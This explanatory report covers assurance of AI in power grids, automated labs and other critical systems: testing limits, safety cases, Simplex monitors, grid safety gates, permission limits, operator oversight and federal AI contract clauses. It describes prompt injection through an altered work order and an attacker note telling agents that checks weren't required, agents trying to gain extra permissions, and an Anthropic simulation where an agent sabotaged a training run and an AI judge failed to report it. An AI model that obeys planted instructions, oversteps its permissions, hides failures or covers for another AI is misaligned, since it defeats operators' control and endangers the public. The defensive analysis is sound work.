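Before the software in an automated laboratory is switched on, nobody runs the experiments it proposes, so there are no results to compare. Staff can still check whether each proposal stays within the permitted ingredients, quantities and temperatures. This is a good test of whether the software keeps to its limits, which the laboratory's safety usually depends on, but it doesn't show whether the proposals are good science.

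### Testing again after a change

If the vendor updates its model every month and a full live trial takes 300 days, the operator will never finish a trial of the version it is using. The operator needs to be able to freeze the version, at least until it has tested the next one.

Makers of conventional machines often improve one weak part and leave the rest alone, so most of their old evidence remains valid. But retraining a neural network can change its behaviour anywhere, so the operator should repeat the whole simulated test, which takes two weeks in the example, and follow it with a few weeks of shadow operation. The operator should do the same after giving an agent new instructions, tools or data sources, because these can change it as much as a new model can. The evidence about the power-flow check remains valid if that software hasn't changed, which is one advantage of basing part of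 the argument on something other than the AI.

Repeated testing and repair also bring diminishing returns. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units, but total testing time had to grow almost twelvefold. Testers find the faults that often cause errors early, but many faults rarely cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

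### What nuclear and aviation regulators accept

Regulators of aircraft and reactors have faced this problem for decades. Civil aviation has long aimed for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for its most critical equipment. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. The target excluded software faults. Certifiers relied instead on a standard for how developers write and check software. Littlewood and Strigini summarised the reasoning in what some people called a caricature: nobody can prove the low failure rate, so "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted".

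Airliners have become extremely safe under this approach, but it relies partly on tracing each piece of code to a written requirement, which nobody can do with the millions of numbers inside a trained model. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has therefore been developing "learning assurance", which examines the training data and the training process. Its 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap on AI safety distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that go on learning in service. It favours introducing AI gradually and gaining experience from lower-risk uses first.

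Nuclear regulators in the United States, Britain and Canada published joint principles on AI in 2024. Under these principles, the scrutiny a system needs depends on its autonomy and the consequences of its failure, much as a buyer would assess the system's authority and the worst hazard within its reach. Britain already requires safety cases for its nuclear sites, so an operator there would have to justify the AI within the plant's existing case. Numerical targets haven't become easier to meet. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the protection system of the Sizewell B reactor needed a failure probability of no more than 10⁻⁷ per demand, and the one for a later British design needed 10⁻⁹.

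Standards bodies have also been cautious. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at integrity level 2 and above. TR 5469, a 2024 technical report from ISO and IEC, sorts AI into three classes: systems that existing safety standards can handle, systems that need additional methods, and systems for which no adequate methods are known. A small, fixed model inside a controller might fit one of the first two. A general-purpose language model that performed the safety function itself would be hard to place outside the third. Neither document offers an accepted way to turn a language model's test results into an integrity level.

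### OpenAI's proposal

AI developers have begun to borrow the idea. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make such cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

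The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that several senior managers would review the case for each training run, and any of them could veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the case in their own performance reviews. These are good incentives, and public agencies could copy them. But the reviewers named, such as the chief scientist, all work for OpenAI.

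The September guidelines covered training but not deployment. By November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and from there to customers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that every developer prove its safeguards adequate before its models cross a set level of capability, but they left open who would enforce this. They would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but outsiders can't verify OpenAI's own figures because they come from internal code.

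A grid operator could use a developer's safety case as part of the evidence in its own safety case, for instance on how often the model conceals its actions. The operator, or someone it trusts, would need to read the developer's case, which would not cover the operator's switches.

### Do safety cases encourage wishful thinking?

Leveson, whose hazard analysis method appears above, has been a prominent critic of safety cases. She objects that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias.

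In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Its makers had completed a safety case for the aircraft only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the case had missed the danger and left many hazards unresolved. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades. Littlewood and Strigini warned about this kind of mistake, because a long record supports only a modest claim about rare failures.

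Using numbers doesn't remove the bias. Littlewood and Strigini reported that some engineers they respected opposed giving failure probabilities for software at all, because they thought it tempted people to delude themselves. In the switching example, an enthusiastic manager could write down 1% for the shared errors where a sceptic would write 10%, and the case would pass. But a reviewer could ask her where the figure came from. An official who judges the system "safe enough" gives a reviewer much less to question. The usual alternative, a checklist of required practices, has a similar problem, because people can complete it without asking whether the system is dangerous.

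The criticism does change how an agency should prepare a safety case. The people who write the case shouldn't be the ones who approve it. A separate team should have the time, money and access to build a case that the system is unsafe, and the agency should judge that team by the faults it finds. The agency should set the pass mark before testing and report every test, including those the system failed before the vendor repaired it. It should finish this work before it announces a launch date or dismisses the staff the system will replace, because after that almost everyone involved will want the system approved.

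## How can the system's authority be limited so that an error stays small?

Testing can't show that an AI system will never give a dangerous command, so an agency also has to limit what such a command can do. Engineers can place a simpler device between the AI and the equipment in a control room, or restrict what the robots in a laboratory can reach. These limits make the system slower or less useful, and several of them work only if the equipment has a safe state, which some equipment doesn't.

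### A monitor and a simple controller

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn in an F-16 fighter, and the aircraft dropped more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. A recently installed safety system detected the coming crash, levelled the wings and pulled up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the rescue to introduce runtime safety monitors, which can override a human or automated controller. The F-16 system's response did not depend on why the aircraft was diving, and it would have been the same if an AI had been flying.

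One common form of this is the Simplex design. In a control room it would work as follows.

1. An unverified controller, such as a neural network, proposes an action.
2. A verified monitor checks whether the equipment would still be within safe limits after that action.
3. If it would, the action goes ahead.
4. If it wouldn't, a simple, verified controller takes over while there is still time to recover.
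5. Once the equipment has settled, the monitor can give control back to the AI.

Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the simple controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat this work when the AI changes, which is a big advantage if the vendor updates its model every month. But they also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the AI itself. If the AI makes frequent mistakes and the monitor has a gap, a mistake will eventually get through.

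The design is safe only if the simple controller can recover from every state the monitor permits. Equipment can still be within its limits when it is too late to recover. In Hobbs and colleagues' example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the simple controller can keep the equipment within its limits from that point on. The monitor has to act before the equipment leaves the recoverable states, so engineers usually leave a margin for how much the equipment's state could change between two checks.

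### A power line with a thermal limit

Suppose a power line must stay below 100 °C because above that temperature it sags too close to the trees. Under the worst command the AI could give, the line heats by 2 °C a minute. The monitor checks it once a minute. The simple controller signals one power station to produce less and another to produce more, but the line keeps heating for the five minutes this takes to work. These figures are illustrative, since real lines heat at rates that depend on the wind, the air temperature and the load.

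If T is the line's temperature at a check, r the fastest heating rate, c the time between checks and d the delay before the simple controller works, the AI may keep control only if

T + r(c + d) ≤ 100

Here r(c + d) is 2 × (1 + 5) = 12 °C, so the monitor must take control away from the AI at 88 °C. If the line is just below 88 °C at one check, it could be just below 90 °C at the next. The simple controller then takes over, and the line peaks just under 100 °C. With a threshold of 95 °C, the line could reach 107 °C even if every component worked as designed.

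A slower fallback has to start at a lower line temperature, which limits when the AI can operate. If the power stations needed ten minutes to respond, the threshold would fall to 78 °C, and the line might stay above that for hours on a hot evening. Disconnecting customers might take only 30 seconds and so raise the threshold to 97 °C, but some people would lose power each time the monitor triggered the fallback. The agency is therefore choosing between a less useful AI and a more disruptive fallback.

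The monitor also has to check whether the second power station has spare capacity. Without it, the simple controller can't cool the line, and 88 °C is no longer recoverable. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), a safe switching rule depends on how well engineers can describe the states from which the fallback can recover. On a power grid, those states change through the day as power stations start up, shut down or reach their limits.

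If the AI regained control of the line too early, say at 87 °C, it might immediately push the temperature back up, and control would switch back and forth every few minutes. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore requires a minimum time under the simple controller, long enough for the system to stabilise. For the line, the rule might be ten minutes below 80 °C.

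The monitor and the simple controller also have to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that a fault in the operating system can crash either of them and remove the protection. If they run on the same computer as the AI, one crash could stop all three.

The design can work with a trained controller. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and Smolka, 2022) applies it to a neural network controlling a microgrid, which is a small local power network. The fallback kept the microgrid safe even when an attacker manipulated the neural network. The safety proof depends on a mathematical model of the microgrid, so it doesn't cover anything the model leaves out.

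A monitor can also correct an action instead of taking over. The monitor in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) simulates each proposed action. If any power line would exceed its limit, the monitor searches a short list of precautionary actions for the one closest to the proposal. This preserves more of the AI's plan, but in an unusual emergency the list may not contain an action that works.

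### Safety gates for grid agents

Language-model agents can propose a much wider range of actions than a controller that adjusts one line. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) gives the example of an altered work order that tells an agent to open a heavily loaded line to clear a fault code. The agent's command would be correctly formatted but could still overload the rest of the network.

Rafy's gate gives the agent no direct access to the equipment. The agent can propose only four things: change a power station's output, open a line, disconnect some customers or do nothing. For each proposal, conventional software uses a model of the grid to calculate what would happen. If the grid would split or exceed a limit, the gate blocks the command, lists the limits the command would break and alerts a person.

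To test the gate, Rafy replaced the language model with a program designed to propose unsafe commands. It proposed 421 of them in 500 simulated attacks on a 14-bus grid. Checking only the commands' format stopped none, and a filter that looked for suspicious text stopped about half. The gate stopped all 421, typically in less than a thousandth of a second.

However, Rafy used the same grid model as the gate to decide which proposals were unsafe, so the perfect score mainly shows that the gate follows its own rules. When the lines' true limits were 20% lower than the model assumed, the gate released 30% of the unsafe commands. This could easily happen in a heatwave, when lines can carry less power than the database lists. When measured demand was wrong by up to 20%, the gate released 5.6%. Like PowerAgentBench-SS, the gate also leaves out voltage limits.

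Xia examined what happens when the agent and the gate rely on the same false data. The test used a simulated local network with 26 solar plants. Solar power raises the voltage, so the operator caps how much each plant may send to the grid. Agents can ask to raise the caps, and a request is unsafe if it would push the voltage more than 5% above normal. The attacker can falsify what the solar plants report through their cloud service.

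The basic gate calculates the voltage from the available measurements and runs standard tests for bad data. It would have rejected 99% of the unsafe requests without an attack, but it approved 95% of them when given false data that the tests couldn't detect.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected in normal operation |
|---|---|---|
| Grid model with tests for bad data | 95% | 3% |
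| The same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| The solar plants report their voltages again | 94% | 3% |
| Four separate smart meters and a small trial step | 3% | 22% |

Larger margins block many safe requests, and an attacker who knows the margin can aim just inside it. Asking the solar plants again doesn't help, because the attacker repeats the lie. Xia's best gate instead reads four smart meters that the attacker doesn't control, near where the voltage should rise most. It adds the predicted rise to each reading and compares each total with the voltage limit. It then applies part of the change and checks that the voltage responds as predicted.

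The protection a gate provides depends on how it uses the meters, as well as on having them. When Xia mixed the same four readings into the overall estimate of the grid's state, the false data largely outweighed them. That gate approved 32% of unsafe requests, while one that checked the readings directly approved 8%, with both set to reject about the same share of safe requests.

The check rejected 22% of safe requests, but Xia had deliberately chosen requests within 1% of the limit, and it rejects almost no safe requests further from it. A more serious weakness appeared when the attacker adapted to the gate. By making the solar plants seem to be running almost at full power already, the attacker could hide how much the voltage would rise, and 87% of unsafe requests got through. Xia responded by calculating the rise from the caps the operator had set instead of the output the plants reported.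 The adaptive attacker then succeeded 20% of the time.

Honest mistakes in the records can also lead the gate to approve unsafe requests. A local network has three sets of wires, called phases, and the records sometimes list a solar plant on the wrong one. With such an error, the basic gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and Xia's best gate approved 12%. The smart meters are less independent here because the same records show which phase each meter is on.

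Xia also put three Claude models in the agent's role. Without a gate, they usually chose to check the smart meters, and under attack they caused no violations in 174 unsafe requests. But when the attacker added a note that checks weren't required, two of the models approved three unsafe requests between them, all of which a compulsory gate would have stopped.

In a further test, two of the models could use the gate as a tool, and did so in at least 93% of cases. Making it compulsory didn't reduce violations, because the gate itself had missed almost all of those that remained. An agency should still make the check compulsory, since this protects against an agent that skips it and reduced the amount of safe solar power released by only 2 to 5 percentage points. After that, better evidence for the gate would probably help more than stricter instructions for the agent.

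### Limits on permissions and size

A gate can check only the commands that pass through it. After the incidents of 2026, an agency should assume that an agent will sometimes try to bypass the gate, so the agent shouldn't hold credentials that would let it do so.

Microsoft has limited the authority of AI agents in the networks that connect its data centres. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 20 agents that can read information about network devices but can't change the devices. When an agent finds a problem, it asks for a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have written and tested. Several people must approve the riskiest changes, and an agent can't start the request for one.

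Malik and colleagues counted no unauthorised changes in eight months, although agents regularly tried to use tools outside their permitted set. The system blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra permissions. These are the company's own figures, and they don't rule out harm from authorised changes. An agent could still cause an outage by picking the wrong playbook. The agents also can't fix problems that nobody has written a playbook for, which are likely to include the strangest and most urgent ones.

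Limiting the size and speed of an agent's actions can reduce the damage when both the agent and the gate are wrong. Dai and colleagues suggest describing an agent's autonomy partly by the range of its actions, its power to commit to them and how quickly it acts, all of which an agency can cap. Suppose a grid agent may disconnect at most 50 MW of demand at a time and must wait ten minutes between actions. It could wrongly disconnect up to 300 MW in an hour, which would be disruptive but probably wouldn't cause a regional blackout.

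The same cap would have made the agent nearly useless in Ohio in 2003. Disconnecting the 1,500 MW that might have prevented the blackout would have taken five hours, and the operators had less than two. A person could be allowed to lift the cap in an emergency, but the protection would then depend on that person's judgement under pressure.

### How reliable is a person's approval?

CISA wants a person involved when AI controls equipment, and many buyers will treat that person as the final safeguard. It makes sense to estimate how often this safeguard will fail, as engineers would for any other. Suppose an agent makes ten switching plans a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, which comes to about 3.7 dangerous plans a year. An operator who catches 90% of them will miss one every two or three years, while an operator who catches half will miss almost two a year.

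Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over contrary evidence, lowers the share of errors that people catch. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Participants who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer mistakes. A switching plan with eight steps takes a lot of effort to check, and staff who have worked with a good system for years will probably think well of it.

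Experienced professionals catch more of a system's errors, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right in 79.7% of cases when the suggestion was right, but in only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. This was an experiment rather than routine screening, and its exact numbers won't carry over to a control room. But it suggests that an operator should measure whether reviewers catch 90% of errors before relying on that rate.

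*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and no automation bias in four. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and were probably hurrying, while studies of experts doing their normal work found much weaker effects or none. Control-room operators are such experts, so automation bias may be weaker among them than laboratory results suggest.

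People can also trust AI too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of US military cadets and members of the public, both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. An operator who refuses a correct recommendation to disconnect customers can do as much damage as one who accepts a bad switching plan. The study measured too much trust only by how often people followed wrong advice, so it doesn't show how often they miss a danger because the AI gave no warning.

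Lack of time probably makes both errors more common. If a proper check takes six minutes, one operator can do ten an hour without a break. When a storm raises the agent's proposals to 30 an hour, she has two minutes for each. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its answers become harder to check, and that explanations don't reliably solve this. A confident one can even make people more likely to accept a wrong answer.

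Xia's results suggest that if the operator approves a plan by reading the agent's summary, her agreement adds little because she relies on the same evidence as the agent. She needs at least one measurement that didn't pass through the agent, shown where she can compare it quickly. Sánchez also suggests that doctors form their own view before they see the AI's answer. An operator could do the same by writing down which lines worry her before opening the plan. That would take several minutes, which may be most of the time the agent was supposed to save.

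### Drills and staffing

When the AI fails, the same people may have to do its work by hand, and how quickly they lose that ability is uncertain. Sánchez describes one study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% of those they later performed without it. The study only compared two periods, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall.

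A newer trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that isn't significant. With so few doctors, the trial can't rule out that their odds of finding one fell by up to about a quarter. The doctors also kept doing the whole examination themselves, whereas an operator whose software plans every switching sequence may not plan one for years.

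Regular drills can restore that practice. Once a month, for example, a shift could plan its switching without the AI while another team uses the AI to watch the live grid. The trainers should record how long the shift takes and how many of its plans break a limit, then schedule more practice if either figure gets worse. Neither colonoscopy study shows how much practice is enough, so the operator will have to work that out from its own drill results.

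Some drills should start with an unannounced failure in a simulator, so that staff have to notice that the AI is wrong, switch it off and take over. Noticing may be the hardest part. These drills also test whether the off switch works, whether the manual displays still exist and whether staff remember the passwords.

Practice can't make up for having too few staff. Suppose planning a switching sequence by hand takes 30 minutes and a storm causes 12 overloads in an hour. The operator then needs six planners. If it has cut the shift to two because the AI normally does the planning, they can handle only four of the overloads in that hour. A drill on a calm day with one overload wouldn't reveal the shortage. The operator has to keep enough staff for a storm, or have others who can arrive in time, and this may use up much of the money the AI was meant to save.

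### Limits in an automated laboratory

A laboratory can often wait, which makes some limits easier to apply. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) of Los Alamos National Laboratory gives the example of an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could make the simulation finish by loosening the accuracy settings or switching off a diagnostic, but that would remove the evidence that something was wrong. Unlike a scientist who did this knowingly, the agent would not be risking a career. DeBardeleben therefore argues that laboratories should set limits before the agent acts, and that whatever proposes an action shouldn't be the only thing that approves it.

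For experiments with physical materials, five kinds of limit are especially useful.

| Limit | How it might work | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted materials | The robots can reach only a stockroom that people have filled from the list | The software can't discover a use for anything else |
| Separate approval for hazardous classes | Toxic, explosive or infectious work waits for a specialist | Hours or days for each batch |
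| Physical interlocks | A separate thermostat cuts the heater's power at 80 °C, whatever the software commands | A technician has to refit the equipment for hotter experiments |
| Custody of samples | Samples go into a locked store, and two people must sign them out | Staff time, and slower sharing with other laboratories |
| Separation of design from synthesis | The software that designs a substance can't order or make it | The loop is no longer closed |

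A list of permitted materials works better than a list of banned ones, because nobody can list a toxin that doesn't exist yet. But permitted materials can be dangerous in combination. Fifty ingredients make 1,225 pairs, and a chemist who spends five minutes on each could review them all in about 100 hours. They also make about 230,000 combinations of four, which is too many to review. The laboratory can reduce this risk by keeping quantities small enough for its ventilation and shielding to contain the worst plausible reaction.

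Separating design from synthesis probably slows the work the most. If a laboratory runs six rounds of experiments in a day and adds a one-day review after each, the same work takes a week. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent run experiments by itself within a range of materials, temperatures and quantities that people approved in advance, and require a new approval to leave that range. The software that checks the range should be simple and separate from the agent, like the monitor in a Simplex design.

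A second AI model may be a poor choice for that check. DeBardeleben describes a simulated experiment by Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and the AI judge reviewing its work shared the objection and didn't report it. Using a model from another company would only partly solve this. A program that compares a temperature with a fixed limit avoids the problem because it doesn't judge whether the experiment should go ahead.

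Custody is most useful when the other limits have failed. A dangerous sample in a locked store can't harm the public, and staff have time to find it. They can detect missing samples by comparing the number the robots made with the total stored or destroyed, using records the agent can't edit. Custody doesn't protect information, though, so it won't stop the agent from sending a dangerous design to another computer.

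### What a 95% effective screen misses

If an automated laboratory proposes 2,000 experiments a day and one in 10,000 is hazardous, it proposes 73 hazardous experiments a year. A screen that stops 95% of them lets about four through.

The laboratory can probably accept four if the worst outcome is a small fire inside a sealed cabinet, but the screen is far too weak if one of the four could produce something that spreads between people. To let through no more than one every ten years, the screen would have to stop about 99.9% of hazardous proposals. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take roughly 2,200 varied hazardous test cases without a miss.

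If the laboratory becomes ten times faster and keeps the same screen, the screen will miss about 37 hazardous proposals a year. To get back to four, it would have to stop 99.5% of hazardous proposals. A laboratory that buys faster robots should therefore review its screen too, even if the software and chemistry haven't changed.

False alarms can weaken the screen, as they do in a control room. If the screen wrongly flags 1% of harmless proposals, it will raise about 100 false alerts for every real one, and the specialist who reviews them may start approving the flagged proposals out of habit.

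A second barrier helps if it fails for different reasons from the first. If interlocks stop 90% of the hazards the screen misses, about one gets through every three years. But if half of the missed hazards are of a kind that neither the screen nor the interlocks can recognise, such as a new toxin that forms at room temperature, two a year still get through. Reducing the number of hazardous proposals is often more effective. If a shorter list of materials makes such proposals ten times rarer, all of these figures fall by a factor of ten, and the reduction doesn't depend on detecting hazards.

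### Systems that cannot simply stop

Under many of these limits, the system blocks an action and waits. That is fine for a robot that moves vials, but it can be dangerous for a chemical reaction that produces its own heat. Switching off the heater doesn't stop such a reaction, and switching off the stirrer or the cooling could make it worse. An experiment like this needs its own procedure for stopping safely, and someone has to test that procedure before the agent starts work.

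A power grid has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Rafy's gate replaces an unsafe command with no action. If a line is already overheating, doing nothing leads to the failure the gate is meant to prevent. Shutting down a nuclear reactor stops the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling long afterwards. In a waterworks, stopping the pumps protects people from a wrong chemical dose but may leave hospitals and firefighters without water.

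Air traffic is harder still, because aircraft can't stop in the air. Suppose controllers can safely direct 12 aircraft in one area by hand, and a new AI system can handle 20. If the AI fails with 20 aircraft in the area, the controllers have eight too many. They might pass some to neighbouring areas, but if those areas use the same system, it may have failed there as well. To meet the Simplex condition, the agency would have to limit traffic to 12 aircraft, or show that it can move the other eight to safety before the controllers lose track. Without that proof, it would be paying for extra capacity it couldn't use.

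## What can the purchase contract secure?

Many of these protections need the vendor's help. An operator can't freeze a version that the vendor keeps replacing, or investigate an accident if only the vendor holds the records. An agency that built its own model could arrange these protections itself, but most agencies will rent one, often through a software company that rents it from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

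When a utility buys a conventional relay, its engineers can read the settings. The relay will keep working the same way unless they change it, even if the manufacturer goes bankrupt. A utility that rents a language model over the internet can't see the training data, so it can't tell whether the model has learned from grids like its own. The developer decides when to update the model, and the utility loses the model if the developer or a government cuts off access.

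Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A utility can run such a model on its own computers, which gives it control over updates and makes the supply much more secure. But developers often keep the training data private, and the utility has to deal with any faults itself. A buyer that rents access to a model instead has to rely on the contract.

### The GSA clause

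The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can buy from. Its clause on language models took effect on 19 October 2026 and applies to new GSA solicitations. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts.

The clause applies if a language model is a "material feature" of the product and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* confirms that this includes agents, so the clause would cover an agent that recommends switching plans. Conventional load forecasters and small trained models inside controllers aren't language models, so the clause probably wouldn't cover them,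 which leaves out much of the AI that works closest to the equipment.

Under the clause, the government may run "automated assessments" of a model's safety, bias, truthfulness and other factors. It may also suspend use "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor dealt with performance issues (FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). An agency could use the testing right to run thousands of simulated grid cases, but "automated" may not clearly cover skilled testers who spend weeks trying to mislead the agent. The right to suspend use is little help to a control room that can no longer work without the product.

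The vendor must also notify the government of several kinds of event. The deadlines below come from FedScoop and Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026).

| Event | Deadline for notice |
|---|---|
| The vendor adds or replaces a language model | 30 days beforehand |
| The developer retires a model | 5 business days after the developer announces it |
| A change materially weakens safeguards or performance, or increases bias | Within 7 days |
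| A security incident may affect government data | Within 72 hours of discovery, then daily updates |
| The vendor learns of a material breach of the clause | Within 72 hours |

Thirty days is useful but may be too short. If an operator needs two weeks to repeat its simulated tests and three weeks of shadow operation, it needs 35 days. Seven days may be too long to wait for news of weaker safeguards. An agent that makes ten switching plans a day could make 70 before the operator hears about the change.

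The incident rule covers harm to data, not physical harm. If an agent raises a power line's limit in the database from 100 MW to 120 MW, it has damaged the integrity of government data, so the vendor would probably have to report the change. If the agent recommends opening the wrong breaker and the operator does so, the data may be intact, so the rule may not apply.

One provision addresses control directly by requiring the vendor to supply "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability". MeriTalk reports that for agents this includes a summary of the steps the system records and an audit trail the agency can retrieve. These records would help an investigator, but a grid operator with 90 seconds to intervene would want to know which means of intervention count as "commercially reasonable".

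### Subcontractors and the cost of leaving

The main contractor must pass the clause's duties on to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews, quoted in FedScoop, had argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". This makes sense for protecting data, since a company that never sees the data can't leak it. But a model's faults come from its developer. If the developer licenses the model to a vendor that runs it on separate servers, the developer may never handle government data. The vendor might then not have to pass any duties on to the developer, which knows most about the model's weaknesses.

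If the government ends an order because the vendor failed to perform, the vendor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the order's value. Suppose an agency pays $400,000 for a switching agent and later spends $300,000 removing it, reconnecting the old tools and retraining staff. The agency could recover at most $100,000 of that $300,000. The cap depends on the software's price, which may have little to do with the cost of removing it from a control room.

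### How much of this concerns safety?

Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) traces the clause to M-25-22, the 2025 OMB memo on buying AI. A later memo, M-26-04, sets out "unbiased AI principles" for language models. On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon sent its buyers three templates for applying those principles: a form for choosing what vendors must disclose, language for solicitations, and language for contracts (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026).

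| Document | Main subject | What it adds on safety |
|---|---|---|
| GSA clause | Government data | Safety tests, the right to suspend, notice of weaker safeguards, means of human oversight |
| M-25-22 | Competition, cost, data rights and dependence on one vendor | Terms that let an agency follow the minimum practices for high-impact AI |
| M-26-04 | Truthfulness and political neutrality | Little, apart from accuracy and admitting uncertainty |
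| Pentagon templates | Evidence that a vendor follows M-26-04 | Little, although buyers may adapt the wording to the level of risk |

Truthfulness has some safety value, because a model that flags incomplete data is less likely to mislead an operator. But a model can be accurate and politically neutral in conversation and still recommend a plan that overloads a power line. An Army Corps of Engineers office buying a language model for a dam would probably receive ready-made contract wording on neutrality, but would have to write its own terms on frozen versions or a tested exit.

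The final GSA clause puts less emphasis on neutrality than the drafts did. It mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and calls for "reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity, but the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that this phrase could mean very different things to different people (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

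Penalties also affect how seriously vendors take a term. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, which discusses the March draft, notes that OMB has called compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment". A vendor that knowingly bills the government while breaking such a term could owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. An agency could use the same wording in its safety terms to get vendors to take them as seriously.

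### Do the terms reach the laboratories?

The clause probably does not apply automatically to purchases at most national laboratories, because it applies when the government is the buyer, and at those laboratories the buyer is the contractor. GSA (2026) also addresses its instructions on the new purchasing rules to its own acquisition staff.

The clause might still apply indirectly, for example if the department bought a model through GSA and supplied it to the laboratories, or let a laboratory order under a GSA contract that contained the clause. If companies join the Genesis Mission as partners and contribute a model in return for access to data and facilities, there may be no purchase, and so no purchasing clause. The department could close both gaps by putting its own terms into its contracts with the laboratories' operators and its agreements with partners.

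### When supply stops

A buyer can lose access to a model because of a dispute unrelated to its own use. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to two, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that after the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and issued the formal decision four days later, on 3 March.

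The decision let the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work. The government also told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

Hegseth had relied on two laws for the designation. In August a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was invalid and unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one.

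The appeals court asked only whether the Pentagon's decision was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority held that a supplier could be a risk without hostile intent, while the dissenting judge thought the law required it.

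In October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that, in the meantime, contractors that rely on Anthropic's models face legal risk and disruption.

The GSA clause's notice periods wouldn't help a control room in this position, because the order comes from the government and the vendor can't promise to prevent it. A second supplier helps only if its product uses a different underlying model. Two switching agents from rival software companies could both run on Claude, and the operator would then lose both on the same day. Even with a suitable replacement ready, the operator would have to rely on the fallback during the five weeks of testing in the earlier example.

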